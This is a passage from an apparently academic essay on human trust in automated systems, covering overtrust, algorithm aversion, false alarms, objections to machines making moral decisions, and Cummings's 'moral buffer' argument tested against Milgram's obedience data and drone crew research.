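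One explanation for the difference is that danger makes people trust more. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people who feel threatened may trust a faulty robot more than they would in safety, and may also be shifting responsibility onto it. But fear does not easily explain the volunteers' behaviour if they did not find the emergency realistic.

The tasks also differed. In the second maze, the robot repeated the job it had just failed at, while in the staged fire it had a new job, which was the one written on its side. In Lee and See's terms, the volunteers may have trusted the robot because of its purpose, despite its poor performance.

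Having someone else to follow may matter even more. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, put 480 people through a simulated office emergency. When a robot offered to lead them all the way to an exit, 75% followed it if it had made no earlier mistake and 60% if it had. With about 60 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. When a crowd was running the other way, the figures were 45% and 12%. So an earlier mistake made a large difference only when people could see an alternative. The volunteers in the smoke had no crowd to follow, which makes their behaviour less surprising.

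None of these experiments establishes what people would do in a real fire. Wagner (2021) writes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that attempts to confirm simulation results with physical robots have had mixed success, and that a convincing emergency is hard to stage safely.

### Newer systems and shorter deadlines

People still follow a lot of wrong advice from current AI systems. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants who saw the most of the model's reasoning followed 65% of its wrong recommendations, the same share as the students in 1999. Unlike the students, they had no perfect gauge to check the advice against, so the figure is weaker evidence of bias. They also went against correct advice more often than the students, who responded correctly to 94% of the events the aid handled properly.

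Reliance still seems to fall more slowly than trust. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, one of which deliberately exposed participants to the AI's errors. Their trust ratings fell afterwards, but their reliance on the AI fell by less. Another study found that people's trust in AI advice fell relative to their trust in human advice when the risk was high, which counts against the idea that danger generally makes people trust machines more.

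Time pressure ought to make overreliance worse, because it leaves less time to check the AI's advice. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Acting as drone operators, participants had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with an AI's recommendation. The researchers expected the shorter deadline to make participants depend more on the AI and so change their decisions. They reported that participants felt less responsible with the AI and under the shorter deadline, but they found no effect of either on how often participants attacked. This is weak evidence against overreliance, because the number of attacks does not measure how often people followed a wrong recommendation.

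Salatino and colleagues describe two experiments that measured this more directly. In a 2024 experiment, people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with automated advice, and they caught fewer of its errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. In a 2022 experiment, people searched X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. They accepted many wrong recommendations from an aid, but having less time hurt their performance with or without it. Some of the harm that looks like overreliance under time pressure may therefore come from rushing itself.

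### When deference is rational

Like the nurse who does best by always deferring, the students with the aid may have had good reason to rely on it. Over all 100 events in the 1999 experiment, they made about 89 correct responses, and the students without the aid made about 84. At the 88 events the aid handled correctly, the scores were about 83 and 72. At the 12 events it got wrong, they were about 6 and 12. The experiment is usually cited as a warning against automation, and according to its abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events at which the aid failed.

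But they would have scored about 95 if they had kept their advantage at the 88 events and matched the other students at the remaining 12. They knew that the gauges were always right, so they should have believed the gauge whenever it contradicted the aid. Not checking would be justified only if checking took attention they needed elsewhere. That is possible, but their joystick scores were no better than those of the students who had to watch every gauge unaided.

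Whether a check is worth making depends on what it costs and what it might prevent. Suppose that the machine is wrong in a share *p* of cases, that a check always reveals the error, that each check costs *c* and that each undetected error costs *L*. Checking every time is then worthwhile if

*pL* > *c*.

The aid's instructions were wrong 6% of the time, so glancing at the gauge was worthwhile if following a wrong instruction was more than about 17 times as bad as the effort of glancing. If a machine is wrong once in 10,000 cases, an error has to be more than 10,000 times as bad as the effort of checking. A poor music recommendation is not that bad, so checking isn't worthwhile. Shutting down the wrong engine easily could be, although a pilot who checks every time will almost never find an error.

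Jovchevski and colleagues think strong automation bias is wrong for a different reason. They argue that it interferes with the operator's autonomy and with her duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. The autonomy argument is not very convincing when she has good evidence that the machine judges better than she does, because deciding whom to believe is itself an exercise of judgement. The duty is harder to dismiss, because an airline or an army may employ a person precisely to catch the machine's errors, and other people then rely on there being two safeguards. If she always defers, there is only one, even if her decisions are as accurate as anyone could expect. She would be failing at that job, but only if she had the time and information to do it.

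## Too little trust

An operator who never defers to a machine also removes a safeguard, because the machine can't correct her mistakes if she ignores it. She may undertrust it, or trust it less than its abilities warrant. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even though the algorithm performs better. It often results from undertrust, but someone can also know that the algorithm is better and still not want it to decide.

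People reject accurate machines because they have seen them make mistakes, because most of the machines' alarms are false, or because they object to machines making decisions at all. Evidence of accuracy should reassure someone who has only seen a machine make a mistake, but it may not persuade someone who thinks no machine should decide who gets parole.

### After a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play a business school admissions officer and use details from past students' applications to predict how well those students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Some participants first made 15 practice predictions and learned the true results, some saw how the model did on 15 students, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the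 model's for ten more students.

On average, the model misjudged a student's percentile rank by 22 points, while participants were off by nearly 27. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own mistakes did not make them less likely to rely on their own judgement in the same way. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when the alternative to the model was another person's predictions. They also found it in a task where people ranked American states by airline passengers and made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. In the smaller of the two airline studies, however, the effect among people who had seen the model do better could be due to chance.

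Some of the lost confidence was deserved. In the larger airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. Those who had watched it perform estimated about 15, still much too high. But they also estimated its average error at about six ranks, when it was just over four, so by that measure they underrated it. On average, they still expected it to make smaller errors than they would. Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

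Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That could be a good reason to prefer a person for a long job, but it was a poor one here because nobody got any feedback to learn from during the paid predictions.

The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they told 288 people that a model's predictions of school students' test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, but 76% did when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. In a larger online study, 47% chose a model they could not change, 71% chose one they could adjust by 10 percentiles, and 68% chose one they could adjust by only 2. People who could adjust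 the model's predictions also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model.

In the airline task, people who could completely overrule ten of the model's twenty predictions were happy to choose the model, but they did no better than people who could not change its predictions at all.

An adjustment of two percentiles hardly affects the result, so people seem to want a say even if it gives them little influence. A designer can use small adjustments to help people accept a good model, but could also use them to make people comfortable with a machine they barely control. Those people might then take the blame for what the machine does.

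### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments appear to show the opposite of algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. They told some participants that the estimate came from an algorithm and the others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply took an average. The researchers then calculated how far each person moved towards the advice:

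weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and moves to 153 has gone halfway to the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. On average, participants gave a weight of 0.45 to advice from the algorithm and 0.30 to advice from other people. The algorithm also had more influence when participants predicted the chart positions of songs and how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

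The two groups of experiments are mostly consistent once we account for what people had seen before they chose. Participants in Logg's experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no results also preferred the model or were indifferent. People seem to start out fairly willing to use an algorithm and become less willing when they see it err.

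People's trust in an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another person, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore overconfidence in one's own judgment. Even a plain statement of the algorithm's error may put people off. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* used a version of this task in which participants were told that the model was off by 4.3 ranks on average, and only 47% chose it over themselves. Comparing that 47% with the 66% is rough, since one experiment involved a single prediction and the other twenty.

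The volunteers who followed a robot through smoke after it had got lost had no obvious alternative, while people who gave up on the prediction model could choose a person's predictions instead.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still trust it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm's advice was based on the guesses of 314 people. One more guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314, so participants should have adopted the advice completely, but they moved their own estimates only 34% of the way toward it. Participants who received one random person's guess moved 24% of the way, when about half would have been best. They gave the person's guess less weight than others gave the algorithm's advice, but came closer to the right weight.

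Undertrust was worse among experts. Seventy American national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people who had received the same advice from an algorithm.

### When most alarms are false

A nurse can also come to distrust an accurate program because of how rare emergencies are. Suppose that her program warns her about 95% of the patients who are about to deteriorate (its sensitivity) and stays silent about 95% of those who are not (its specificity). If one patient in 100 is about to deteriorate, 10,000 patients will produce these results:

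| | About to deteriorate | Not about to deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

The program is right about 95% of patients, but only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are true. The nurse notices the alarms and has no reason to notice the 9,405 times it was correctly silent, so the program will seem much worse to her than it is. Calibrated trust here means expecting few alarms to be true while relying heavily on silence, which is right more than 99.9% of the time.

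Whether she should answer an alarm depends on what she gives up to do so, as with checking a machine's advice. Only about one alarm in six is true, so responding makes sense only if the harm she might prevent is at least about six times as bad as the loss from responding. If the response is a short walk and the harm is a cardiac arrest, she should answer every alarm. If each alarm takes her away from another very sick patient, ignoring many of them can be sensible. But if she ignores half of them at random, she will miss about 47 of the 95 patients whom the program correctly identified.

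She can do better if she has a quick way to tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose she checks a second sign that is as accurate as the program and errs independently of it, and responds only when that sign confirms the alarm. She would then respond to about 115 patients, of whom 90 really are deteriorating. She would miss five of the true alarms but avoid responding to 470 of the false ones.

The designer could also help by raising the specificity to 99%. If sensitivity stayed the same, there would be 99 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would be true. In practice, a program adjusted to sound fewer alarms usually misses more emergencies, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one patient. Whoever makes that decision may share the blame when a nurse ignores a true alarm, because they decided how often she would hear a false one.

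### Objecting to machines that decide

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked people how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make decisions that could ruin or end a life. On a five-point scale, people rated a human parole board 3.42 and a computer 1.80. In another experiment, a computer or a doctor decided to operate on a child who would otherwise probably be paralysed, at a 5% risk of killing him. When the child died, people rated the doctor's decision 2.81 and the computer's 1.91.

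When the operation succeeded, people still rated the doctor higher (3.43) than the computer (2.71), although both had made the same decision with the same result. The same was true of a successful military drone strike. This suggests that people object partly to a machine making the decision, and not only to the worse decisions they might expect from it.

Bigman and Gray think that people object partly because machines lack a full mind, meaning the ability both to think and to feel. In most of their experiments, people who saw less of these abilities in the decision-maker also found its decisions less acceptable. This is only a correlation, and a direct test gave the idea little support. When a computer spoke in an emotional voice and described itself as having feelings, people thought it somewhat more capable of feeling but rated it hardly more acceptable (2.43, compared with 2.29 for an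 expressionless computer). Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with emotions may be unsettling, which could have cancelled out any benefit.

Another possible explanation is that a machine cannot answer for what it does. A doctor can explain herself to the parents, apologise and lose her licence. These experiments did not test whether people would accept a machine more readily if a named person had to answer for it.

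Many people drop their objection to the computer when its success rate is much higher than the doctor's. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. However, the higher rate made a difference only when people saw both rates side by side and chose between them. When each participant rated only one decision-maker, a success rate of 95% did not make either the doctor or the computer significantly more acceptable than a rate of 75%, even though all participants knew that the average doctor's rate was 75%.

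Most people would accept a machine as an adviser. Out of 100 participants, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and four wanted the computer to decide alone. The most popular option may not be the safest. Suppose there are only two choices, the doctor is right 75% of the time, the computer is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. By the same reasoning as for the nurse, the doctor would have to accept the computer's advice in more than 84% of the cases where it was right and he was wrong to have any chance of doing better than the computer alone.

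### Does the aversion survive current AI?

Much of this evidence predates the AI systems that people now use every day. Recent reviews suggest that aversion has weakened but has not disappeared everywhere. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded less favourably to AI than to the alternative, by a small margin of 0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the alternative would beat a randomly chosen rating of AI about 56% of the time. The difference was close to zero in the most recent years, especially for judgements of competence, and it was smaller in more realistic experiments.

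*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to explain why people favour AI for some tasks and not others. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), it drew on 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants and found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. MIT Sloan reports elsewhere that they prefer it for forecasting a product's sales or dating a painting. But they often prefer a human doctor to diagnose skin cancer, even if the AI is more accurate, because they think a doctor will consider their particular circumstances.

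These reviews reach different conclusions about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, while MIT Sloan reports that people appreciated AI more when it was tangible, as with a restaurant robot. The reviews cover different sets of studies, and we may not be able to infer much about a robot that drives a car from one that serves food.

Aversion may be fading partly because AI is becoming normal. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm missed 16 of 30 students who would fail to graduate. When participants read that colleges usually relied on human officers, they rated the algorithm's mistakes 5.01 out of 6 for seriousness and the officer's identical mistakes 4.23. When they read that colleges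 usually relied on algorithms, the ratings were closer, at 4.91 for the algorithm and 4.60 for the officer.

Tariq and colleagues conclude that people are partly biased against whichever option is unusual. But most of the change came from harsher judgements of the human officer, whose rating rose by 0.37, while the algorithm's fell by only 0.10. So if algorithms become the usual choice, people may become less forgiving of each other's mistakes without becoming much more forgiving of the algorithms'.

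Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion in a preregistered experiment. People evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. But rating an answer is easier than giving up one's own. In the 2026 used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, most overrides made the answer worse. People may still use too little of AI's good advice even if they no longer dislike AI much.

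### Mistaken distrust and fair demands

Undertrust is an error when someone believes a machine is worse than the available evidence shows. People can refuse a machine's decision without making this error. A prisoner might accept that a program predicts reoffending better than a parole board does and still want a person to decide his case. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) includes the wish for agency and control among the causes of aversion, and people can have this wish without misjudging the machine's accuracy.

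One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the person would still object if the machine were clearly better. Many of the participants who switched to the computer when its success rate was 95% had presumably been worried mainly about its performance. The 28% who stayed with the doctor either cared about something else or did not believe the figures.

The prisoner may want reasons, redress or a decision made by a person. If he wants reasons, he may be trying to find out whether the program used a false record, which even a very accurate program might do. If he wants redress, he needs someone with the power to reverse the decision and compensate him. The board can meet both demands and keep the program's accuracy if it explains the program's results and hears appeals. The demand that a person decide is harder to meet, because the person may make a worse decision.

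The weight that last demand deserves depends on who bears the extra risk. A patient who chooses a doctor with a 75% success rate over a computer with a 95% rate accepts that risk himself. A hospital that makes this choice for 100 patients should expect 20 more failures, and it would need a very good reason to do so. In parole decisions, mistakes can harm both prisoners and the public, so neither group's preference can settle the matter.

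### The case of driverless cars

People object to driverless cars on both grounds. When Bigman and Gray asked who should make life-and-death decisions on the road, people rated a human driver 4.33 out of 5 and a computer program 2.80. Zehnle and colleagues also found more negative responses to AI in transport, among other areas.

Someone might refuse to ride in a driverless car because she thinks it is more likely to crash than a human driver. Crash records could prove her wrong, but it matters who produced them. The companies that run driverless cars count their own miles and often publish their own comparisons with human drivers. Those comparisons may be right, but they are fair only if they cover similar roads and count the same kinds of crash.

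Injury records can show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers much sooner than death records can. Human driving in the United States leads to roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a fleet of driverless cars were exactly as dangerous, we would expect three deaths in 300 million miles, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5% (*e*⁻³). So even a fleet that has never killed anyone must drive about 300 million miles before its record is good evidence that it kills fewer people than human drivers would. Crashes that injure someone are far more common, so tens of millions of miles can be enough to show a large difference. Someone who knows that a fleet has a much better injury record but still insists that it injures more people is undertrusting it, though she could reasonably be less sure about deaths.

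Some people object to a program choosing whom to put at risk, or worry that nobody will be held responsible for a death. Crash records do not resolve either concern. Pedestrians have particular reason to object, because they never agreed to share the road with the program. A company can partly address their objection by compensating the people its cars injure and giving investigators its driving logs. Requiring a human driver would address it more fully, but if the cars are safer than human drivers, it would also lead to more injuries, including to pedestrians.

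## The moral buffer

Putting a person in charge of a machine protects pedestrians or patients only if that person feels responsible for the outcome. Cummings argues that the machine itself can weaken this feeling. She calls the cause a moral buffer, which can be an interface or an automated recommendation. She raised the problem for weapon controls in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) and extended it to medicine in a 2006 article.

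This worry predates computer screens. *Crimes of Dispassion* quotes the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared early in the atomic age that people could take part "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they could neither see nor imagine.

### The argument

Cummings does not set out her argument formally, but it comes to this:

1. An interface puts physical and emotional distance between its users and the people their decisions affect.
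2. Users come to treat automated advice as a legitimate authority.
3. Users ascribe agency to the machine, often without noticing.
4. The machine joins the group over which responsibility spreads.
5. People feel less answerable for a harm when they are far from the victim, follow an authority or share the act with another agent.
6. So an interface or an automated recommendation can make its users feel less answerable for the harm they do.

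All five premises are empirical, and each could be true of one system and false of another. The conclusion is also empirical. It is only that a buffer can form, and it concerns what users feel. Whether users are less to blame is a moral question that no study of feelings can settle. Cummings also claims that people who design systems capable of harm have a moral duty to consider this effect.

Distance, authority, agency and sharing are separate arguments for the conclusion, so evidence against one doesn't refute the others. She supports them unequally, citing famous experiments and military history for distance, research on automation bias for authority, and a few small studies for agency. On sharing, she calls it "likely" that the machine joins the group, but says that this needs much more research.

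In *Unmanned Robotics & New Warfare*, Cummings (2010) later used "moral buffer" differently, to mean people's greater readiness to use deadly force at a distance. This behaviour can have causes other than a weaker sense of responsibility. A pilot may fire more readily from far away because she is safe there, and still feel fully responsible for what she does.

### What a moral buffer is not

The closest idea is moral disengagement, which can happen without a machine. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) argues that people mostly refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but that they can switch this self-condemnation off. They can justify the harm by a good cause, give it a harmless name or compare it with something worse. They can pass responsibility up to an authority or spread it across a group. They can also play down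 the damage, blame the victims or think of them as less than human.

A moral buffer is something outside a person's mind that can make the mental process of moral disengagement easier. Cummings calls such buffers "conduits" for it. A screen that shows no bodies makes the damage easy to play down, and a recommendation gives the user something to shift responsibility onto. A buffer might also work without any disengagement, because someone who has never pictured the people inside a building has no self-condemnation to suppress.

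Suppose a planner approves a missile strike that her software recommends. The software is a moral buffer if she thinks "the computer chose the target" and therefore gives the expected deaths less weight than she would have if she had read the same facts on paper. This differs from social loafing, where she checks the strike less carefully because a colleague will check it too, and from obedience, where she approves it because a superior told her to. It also differs from emotional self-protection, where she puts off her distress until the end of her shift but may still have weighed every expected death.

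Cummings distinguishes the moral buffer from obedience because the users she has in mind will be decision makers with their own authority. She accepts that police officers, doctors and soldiers need some emotional distance to do their jobs, but she objects to technology that creates distance in order to make killing more palatable. Purpose is a poor test, though, because the same screen can both steady an operator and dull her judgement. It seems better to ask whether the distance changes the operator's decision or only how she feels about it.

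### A hospital score and a cartoon dog

APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) is a tool that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommend that doctors use it only as advice when deciding whether to withdraw life support. Cummings describes how overworked staff could come to rely on it more and more because it has been consistently accurate. Its recommendation would go from one piece of evidence to a rule of thumb, and then to the default. In practice, the recommendation would then determine the decision, even though nobody had changed the software or the hospital's policy. A doctor could tell herself that the computer made the decision to turn off the life support.

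This would be dangerous because APACHE predicts well for groups but not for individuals. Suppose 100 patients have the same very bad score. Of these, 95 will die whatever the doctors do and five would recover with treatment, but the doctors cannot tell from the score which five. If the staff withdraw life support from everyone with that score, all 100 will die and the prediction will seem to have been right every time. The staff will then trust the tool even more, and no record will show that five patients could have lived.

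Cummings gives no case of a doctor who let APACHE decide in this way, so the example illustrates her argument but isn't evidence for it. A doctor can also rely on the score and still take responsibility for the decision. She might say that patients like this one almost never survive, and that she has looked for a reason to treat him as an exception and found none. If the tool does act as a buffer, physical distance isn't the cause, because the doctor may be standing at the patient's bedside.

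The other example is a program for planning missile missions, in which a happy cartoon dog represented the help feature. Cummings suggests that such a cheerful figure could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they are planning. She considers the argument that the dog might relieve their stress, but replies that making the task seem fun is the wrong way to do that.

The dog could only affect planners by setting a mood, since it does not hide information or recommend targets. Bandura cites a 1975 experiment in which people behaved much more cruelly when an aggressive act had a sanitised name, and a cartoon may have a similar effect. But Cummings offers no evidence that the dog affected anyone. This would be easy to test by giving planners the same missions with and without the dog, then comparing how long they spend on the expected casualties and how responsible they feel.

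### Milgram's four distances

The experimental evidence on distance comes from studies that Stanley Milgram describes in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" an electric shock for every mistake in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. Cummings reports that 70% of participants refused when they could see the learner, compared with 35% when he was out of sight and out of contact.

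Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the numbers against the original data sheets. Each of these four versions had 40 participants:

| Where the learner was | Went to 450 volts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, no cries | 26 | 35% |
| Next room, audible cries | 25 | 37.5% |
| Same room | 16 | 60% |
| Same room, with the participant holding his hand to a shock plate | 12 | 70% |

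The 70% figure therefore comes from the version that required touch. When participants could see the learner but did not have to touch him, 60% refused. This still supports Cummings, but the gap is 25 percentage points instead of 35. If distance made no difference, a gap of 25 points or more would occur by chance about one time in forty. The additional ten points when touch was required could easily be due to chance.

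Hearing the learner scream made almost no difference to whether participants obeyed. Even in the version without screams, he pounded on the wall at 300 volts and then stopped answering, so participants had some reason to think he was suffering. This evidence seems to have restrained them less than having him in the room.

Milgram suggested several reasons. A participant who is far from the victim may know that he is causing pain without feeling anything about it, as a bombardier might. He can more easily forget the victim, who cannot look back at him. Pressing a switch in one room and hearing a scream from another may not feel like a single event. The participant is also in a room with the experimenter, so the two can form a group that excludes the victim. People may also learn in everyday life not to hurt those near them, without extending the habit to those far away.

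Distance made people less likely to resist an order, but it did little by itself. In another version, the learner was again in the next room, but participants chose the voltage themselves, and only one in 40 went to the maximum. This is a problem for Cummings, because the users she describes are not following orders. Her argument depends on automated advice having some of the experimenter's influence, which Milgram did not test.

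Milgram's results give more support to the idea that sharing an act weakens responsibility. When participants only read out the test questions and a partner pressed the switch, 37 of 40 continued to the end, and they excused themselves by saying the partner was responsible. The partner was an actor who never objected, which may also have encouraged them. Across 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, Haslam and colleagues found that being closer to the victim and taking a direct part in shocking him each predicted less obedience after controlling for the other.

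All these figures need some caution. Many participants doubted that the shocks were real, and recordings show that the experimenter often departed from his script. Milgram also compared versions that he had run at different times. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a newer study that varied distance within a single experiment to avoid this problem, and reports that people obeyed more when the authority was close to them.

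### Do soldiers resist killing at close range?

Cummings takes her military evidence from Dave Grossman, a former army officer and psychologist who thinks people have a deep resistance to killing, which weakens with distance. On his scale, resistance is high in hand-to-hand fighting and low for the crews of bombers and artillery. He reports many refusals to fight at close quarters but almost no refusals to fire from far away. He also thinks screens and thermal sights create "mechanical" distance, which he calls "Nintendo warfare".

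For close combat, Grossman relies heavily on S. L. A. Marshall, who wrote about American infantry in the Second World War. Grossman repeats Marshall's claim that only 15% to 20% of riflemen fired at an exposed enemy, in a passage that Isegoria's *Killology Research Group* (2005) reproduces. Book and Sword's *Against A Noble Lie* (2021) points out that Marshall left no records of the interviews he said this claim came from.

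The military historian Robert Engen (2012), in *Killing for their Country*, argues that Marshall's claim is demonstrably false and that biology and psychology offer little support for an innate resistance to killing. His evidence comes from surveys that Canadian infantry officers completed within a few weeks of leaving combat. History News Network's *Historian analyzes Second World War surveys* reports his finding that the vast majority of Canadian infantrymen took part in firefights. Officers may have flattered their men, and a soldier can fire without trying to hit anyone. But if most riflemen did shoot at the enemy, they were less reluctant to kill at close range than Marshall claimed, so distance would have less reluctance to remove.

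Even if Marshall was right, his account does not show that distance was the cause. According to Grossman's summary, soldiers almost always fired weapons that needed a crew, such as machine guns, and firing increased greatly when a nearby leader demanded it. A machine-gun crew and a rifleman in the same trench are equally far from the enemy, so something other than distance, perhaps the presence of comrades, must explain why one fired and the other did not. Bombers and artillery also have crews and commanders, so Grossman's scale cannot separate the effect of distance from theirs.

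### Crews who watch the people they kill

Research on drone crews, who may kill from thousands of miles away through a screen, suggests that distance does not reliably create a moral buffer. For *Drone crews and moral engagement*, Lee (2017) watched British Reaper crews carry out missile strikes during operations against Islamic State and interviewed 72 members of the Reaper community. One pilot described watching a man for weeks, seeing him play with his children, and then staying after the strike to see his family receive the body. Crews regularly refused shots that might have killed civilians, even when this meant leaving friendly soldiers under fire. Lee concludes that high-definition video draws crews further into events.

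Some drone operators later suffer for what they did. Moral injury is damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, cites a comparison that found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of manned aircraft in rates of mental health diagnoses, including post-traumatic stress disorder and depression. He also cites studies that found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews. None of these studies measured moral injury directly, and work schedules could explain some of the symptoms. The US Air Force blamed heavy workloads when nearly half its drone operators reported high stress. Bandura (2017), in *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, thinks seeing the people they killed was the more likely cause. He writes that close-up video of dead civilians haunted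 the operators, but the deaths of combatants, which they thought justified, did not.

Milgram's experiments help explain why a screen need not be a buffer. Video lets crews see suffering and makes the target hard to forget, although he cannot see them. Familiarity may also matter more than physical distance. When the learner was a friend or relative of the participant, only three of 20 participants gave the maximum shock, even though he was in the next room. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition* quotes a note from 1962 in which Milgram wrote that a learner who comes closer "becomes a real person, acquires a face". A crew that has watched a man for weeks may come to see him in the same way.

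Defending the moral buffer, Bandura (2017) answered Lee in *Moral disengagement revisited* that soldiers can be morally engaged in a mission while disengaging from the killing it requires. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. If calm crews count as disengaged and distressed crews count as people whose disengagement failed, any crew fits the theory. Researchers would need to measure disengagement before a strike and see whether it predicts what the crew does.

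A better reply is that guilt can come late. Alexander cites the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who observes that troops in distant warfare often feel detached from killing and may not come to terms with it until long after their service. If a pilot feels little when she fires but guilty ten years later, the buffer still existed when she made the decision, so her guilt is not evidence against it. British crews' refusals to take some shots are better evidence because the crews made those decisions at the time. The refusals show that distance did not stop those crews from caring about civilians, though crews elsewhere may have different rules and worse information.

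The strongest reply is that distance and automation are separate mechanisms. People take part in every step of a drone strike, from finding the target to firing, so we can learn about distance from the crews' experience, but very little about automated advice. A doctor using APACHE has automated advice but no distance from the patient. The air-defence operator with her ten-second veto has both, since she sees only a track on a screen, labelled with the computer's classification.

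New systems may bring more operators into her position. The 2004 article warned that swarms of weapons would take human decision makers even further out of the process. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, explains that people who supervise large drone swarms work from combined displays of information that software has already filtered, scored and ranked. A three-person Reaper crew can follow one man for weeks, but someone supervising fifty drones at once could not know fifty targets in that way, however good the cameras are.

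### The machine as another agent

The evidence that people shift responsibility onto machines is weaker. Cummings cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, which suggested that they held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. But a student can blame the computer a little without blaming its user any less, and these students were not talking about harm they had done themselves. She also mentions airline pilots who ask of their automation, "What is it doing?" These pilots are talking about the machine as an agent, but they are still paying attention.

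Treating a machine as an agent can even bring people closer to it. Alexander recounts reports that bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, held funeral-like rituals for some of them and occasionally risked their lives to protect one. He suggests that soldiers could come to feel responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as a commander does for the actions of her troops. He compares these soldiers to the philosopher Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through no fault of his own and still feels a regret that other people do not. The reports are anecdotes, and people who mourn a robot might still blame it for a mistake. But the reports count against assuming that seeing a machine as an agent always makes its user feel less responsible.

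People may also shift responsibility to a machine because they overlook the human agency behind it. Milgram noticed that some participants responded to "the experiment requires that you continue" as if the experiment were a force of nature, forgetting that a person had designed it and wanted it to go on. He called this "counter-anthropomorphism". A doctor who says "the computer decided" may be doing the same thing, even if she doesn't think of the software as a colleague. She may have forgotten that people chose what it would measure and that her hospital chose to use it.

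Cummings's claim about groups also raises a problem for her own proposals. In 2006 she suggested involving as few people as possible in each decision, so that responsibility would not spread. In 2010 she hoped that drone video would make strikes more ethical because lawyers, politicians and commanders could all watch it and agree on what to do. More viewers might well catch more mistakes, but by her earlier reasoning each would feel less responsible for the strike.

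## Experiments on felt and assigned responsibility

If Cummings is right, people who act through a machine will feel less responsible for the harm they do. They might also behave worse, and other people might blame them less. These effects need not occur together. An air-defence operator could feel less responsible because the computer classified the track, yet still check it as carefully, and an inquiry could blame her just as much. Most experiments measure only one or two of these three effects.

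### Feeling responsible

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how responsible people feel when a machine limits their options. Their 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos. In each, an alarm announced an emergency, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions as unsafe, so that some participants could choose from all six and others from four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the system always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

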